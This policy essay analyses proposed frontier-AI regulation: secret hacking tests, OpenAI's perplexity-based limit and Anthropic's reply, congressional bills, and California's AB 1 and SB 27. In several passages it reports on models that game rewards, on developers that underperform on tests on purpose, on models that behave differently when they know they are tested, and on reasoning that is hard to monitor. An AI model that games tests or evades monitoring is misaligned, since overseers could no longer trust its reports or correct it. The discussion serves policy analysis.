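In a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published in September, a coalition argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The coalition wanted binding government standards and compulsory independent tests, both before a company releases a model publicly and before it uses one internally. This is a good point, because a company is most likely to break a promise when keeping it would be expensive, for example when a rival is about to release a better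 model.

### Secret criteria and the incentive not to look

There are good reasons to keep a hacking test secret. Developers who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and publishing the test might suggest methods to attackers. Nvidia designed the A800 chip around a published formula within about a month, which would have been impossible if the formula had been secret.

But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not rely on developers for funding. This would take more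 time, but some qualified outsiders could look for errors while the test stayed secret.

The federation also wants the government to publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners, and the case for secrecy is much weaker here. A security company that gets the best model a month before its competitors has a valuable advantage. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials chose the company for its expertise or its connections.

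The larger weakness is that even a very dangerous model isn't covered unless its developer asks for the assessment. Developers therefore have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned of this problem in laws that apply only to models with proven dangerous abilities.

Legislators could avoid this by using another measure, such as training compute or research spending, to decide who has to take the test. The results would then determine what the developer had to do, much as Heim and Koessler proposed for compute. Someone other than the developer should also run the test, since a developer that wants a low score can put little effort into bringing out the model's abilities.

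### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by pre-training loss, or equivalently by "perplexity", and use this measure to inform shared safety standards. Developers can measure it before a model has learned to follow instructions.

Pre-training loss is the prediction error that scaling laws describe, measured on text the model hasn't seen. For each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p:

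| Probability given to the correct token | Loss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 4.61 |

The model's overall loss is its average loss over a long text, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on some of its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the first models that solved open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. This drop may matter more than its size suggests, because the remaining errors are on the hardest parts of the text, where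 a good prediction may require real understanding.

Progress has also sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for the evaluation organisation METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a "concrete milestone". According to 凤凰网, Pachocki sees three advantages in using loss, from which perplexity is calculated. Loss reflects a broad range of abilities in one number, models don't reach a maximum score on it, although they do on many tests, and a fall in loss may give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought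 to test for.

A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a limit that moves only after a real improvement in safety would still slow developers down. But OpenAI has not specified the first limit, the milestone for passing it, or who would decide whether a company had reached that milestone.

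### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss figures and agreed that developers must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out everything a model learns after pre-training.

凤凰网 reports the comparison for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

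| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was considerably more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, although their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

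In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Across 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a given loss rose by about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the same is true of the leading developers, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of their progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because developers would move people and chips to kinds of training the limit didn't cover. Ivanov points out, though, that halving the speed might still be worthwhile.

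Loss is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtle change to the training method that raised loss and did little harm to the finished model. Kaplan adds that customers don't care about loss, so a company can make it look worse with almost no harm to its business. To get a worse score on a general capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its product.

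Kaplan's most worrying argument is that limiting pre-training could make models less safe. Developers would apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller pre-trained models, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores by any means. Anthropic tested four of its recent models for misbehaviour, with lower scores being better. The largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, and the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19.

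This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes, because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test. The four models also differ in more than their pre-training. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan expects the monitoring models to improve too.

Each company's position fits its interests to some extent. OpenAI's o1 and o3 improved greatly through reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss would not restrict. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 in April to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, so a limit on loss would interrupt a method that is working well for it. But that method is also working well for OpenAI, and a limit would interrupt it there too. Anthropic's preferred measures also include the capability index, on which its best released model scores 179.4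 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. The gap may not be real, because Anthropic tested its own models at their best settings and OpenAI's at public ones. If the gap is real, a common limit on that index would stop Anthropic first.

The two companies' loss figures do not show which is ahead, because each company measures loss on its own code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for the measurement. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better training methods that they could not fully use under the limit. Progress could then suddenly catch up if the limit ended or one company broke it, and someone could also steal the methods. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, preferably with restrictions on research into better pre-training methods, because even a temporary delay gives safety researchers more time.

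Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add several other measurements. These include the capability index and tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and he would also track how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to allow. Kaplan also supports a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait some days before using a new internal model to develop stronger ones. The waiting period seems the most practical of the proposals, because an evaluator inside the company could check when it began using the model for that work.

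### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, three major bills on frontier AI were before Congress, and none had become law. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in what their main duties apply to.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act mostly regulates developers. The original July version set audit, incident-reporting and risk-management duties according to the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The revised version has no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the bill's original Republican sponsor, is not formally sponsoring the revised version.

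Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, and independent organisations would carry out the evaluations. This is the licensing idea that Altman and others supported in 2023, and it is as hard to apply to a general-purpose model now as it was then.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would go further and regulate development. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, internal or external. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into frontier models. It could require a set level of human oversight.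 Hashim and colleagues think this power would allow the center to ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on how fast capabilities grow would need a unit of measurement. Anthropic's released models rose from 169.9 with Fable 5, in June, to 179.4 with Fable 5.2, less than six months later, on the company's version of the Epoch AI index. A limit of ten points a year would have allowed that rise but left the company only half a point until the following June. But the same rise in the index can mean different increases in danger, because ten points gained mostly from better writing would add less danger than ten gained from better hacking.

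Anthropic has also been drafting legislation. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates objected, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws. A government that had to prove a catastrophe was imminent would often learn of the danger too late to prevent it, particularly if the company held the evidence.

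Anthropic has separately argued since June for a compute threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. David Sacks objects that such a threshold could raise costs for smaller developers. His objection would be persuasive if compute were the only test, but it is much weaker if the law also exempts companies below a certain revenue, as California's does.

### California's AB 1 and SB 27

On 7 December 2026 California legislators introduced two bills that would build on SB 53. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the first, AB 1, would lower SB 53's compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, place evaluators inside companies and strengthen enforcement. It would also treat "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build its own successors, as a catastrophic risk. The lower threshold should cover some models that SB 53 misses, though a developer could still train a capable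 model below it.

SB 27, California State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would apply to AI research. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large frontier developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would check the reports. The bill would also cap the compute a company could use to build more capable systems.

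The state's Office of Emergency Services could set these limits, require a minimum share for reducing risks, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the office would adjust the limits every quarter.

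A limit on the share of compute used for research would need frequent adjustment. Suppose a company uses 60% of its compute for research and the state limits it to 30%, which cuts its research compute in half. If its total compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, the total doubles in six months and research compute returns to its original level. Better algorithms would shorten the delay further. The limit also gives the company a reason to buy more chips, since the amount of compute it may use for research grows with its total.

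Sorting the compute into categories would also be difficult. A company might train a model to find mistakes in its own work and report this as safety research, although the training would also make the model more capable. Evaluators could check how many chips ran a job far more easily than they could determine its purpose. Requiring a minimum share of compute for safety would make disputes over classification worse, because each job reclassified as safety research would help the company meet two requirements.

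Some people who work for companies the bills would regulate support them. Mowshowitz, who endorses both bills, notes that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports them, while a colleague of Wolfe's likes AB 1 but worries about limits on the share of compute. Neither view is company policy. A third bill in the California package would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. All three bills could therefore change considerably.

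### The model that never leaves the company

The new proposals differ most in how they treat the third test case, a powerful model that a developer uses only for its own research.

| Measure | What it mainly regulates | Would it cover the internal model? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Models with strong cyber abilities | Only if the developer asks for an assessment |
| Shared limit on loss | Pre-training | Yes, but not later training |
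| FRONTIER Act, revised | Developers | Perhaps, through audits and risk assessments |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | Probably not through the approval requirement |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Models, and the speed of development | Yes, before internal use |
| AB 1 | Developers and models above 10^25 operations | Yes, if the model is above the threshold |
| SB 27 | Compute spent on AI research | Yes, even if no single training run is large |

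Even when a developer asks for an assessment under the executive order, the government's 30 days of access come before a planned release to trusted partners, so a developer with no such plan has no date to count from. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement has a similar gap and could encourage a developer to keep its best model for internal research, where the model might speed up AI development more than it would as a product.

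SB 27 covers this case most directly, because the research requires compute and the monthly reports would show the company using a large share of its compute for it. The state could then delay the model's use while evaluators examined it. But if SB 27 keeps SB 53's revenue test, it will also fail to cover a laboratory that has investors but no customers. If legislators removed the test, a limit on the share of compute used for research would severely restrict that laboratory, because it has no customers to use the rest of its chips.

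### Competition and government power

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026. The Rupture Brief quotes Altman and Brockman as saying this came "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. These pauses are evidence that the companies take the risk seriously, but neither can know how long the other will wait. A law that applied to both would remove much of that problem. It would also avoid the antitrust questions that can arise when competitors agree to hold back products.

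It would do less about China, whose best models are some months behind American ones. A long American pause could close that gap. The gap might shrink by less than the length of the pause, because Chinese developers learn partly by distilling American models and would have fewer new ones to copy. But this effect is uncertain, and it would not protect the American lead if someone stole methods that American companies had discovered and were waiting to use.

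Limits on development would also give officials a lot of power over a few very valuable companies. An agency that decides how much research each laboratory may do can favour one over another. The executive order already lets the NSA see some of the strongest hacking tools before almost anyone else, and the NSA has its own uses for them because it spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones.

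SB 27 would require formal findings, which a company could challenge in court. The SAFE draft would give companies less protection at first. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt development by emergency order would start almost immediately, while most of the draft's other measures would take 18 months to start. For more than a year, the Secretary might therefore have to decide whether a model was too dangerous without any government standards.
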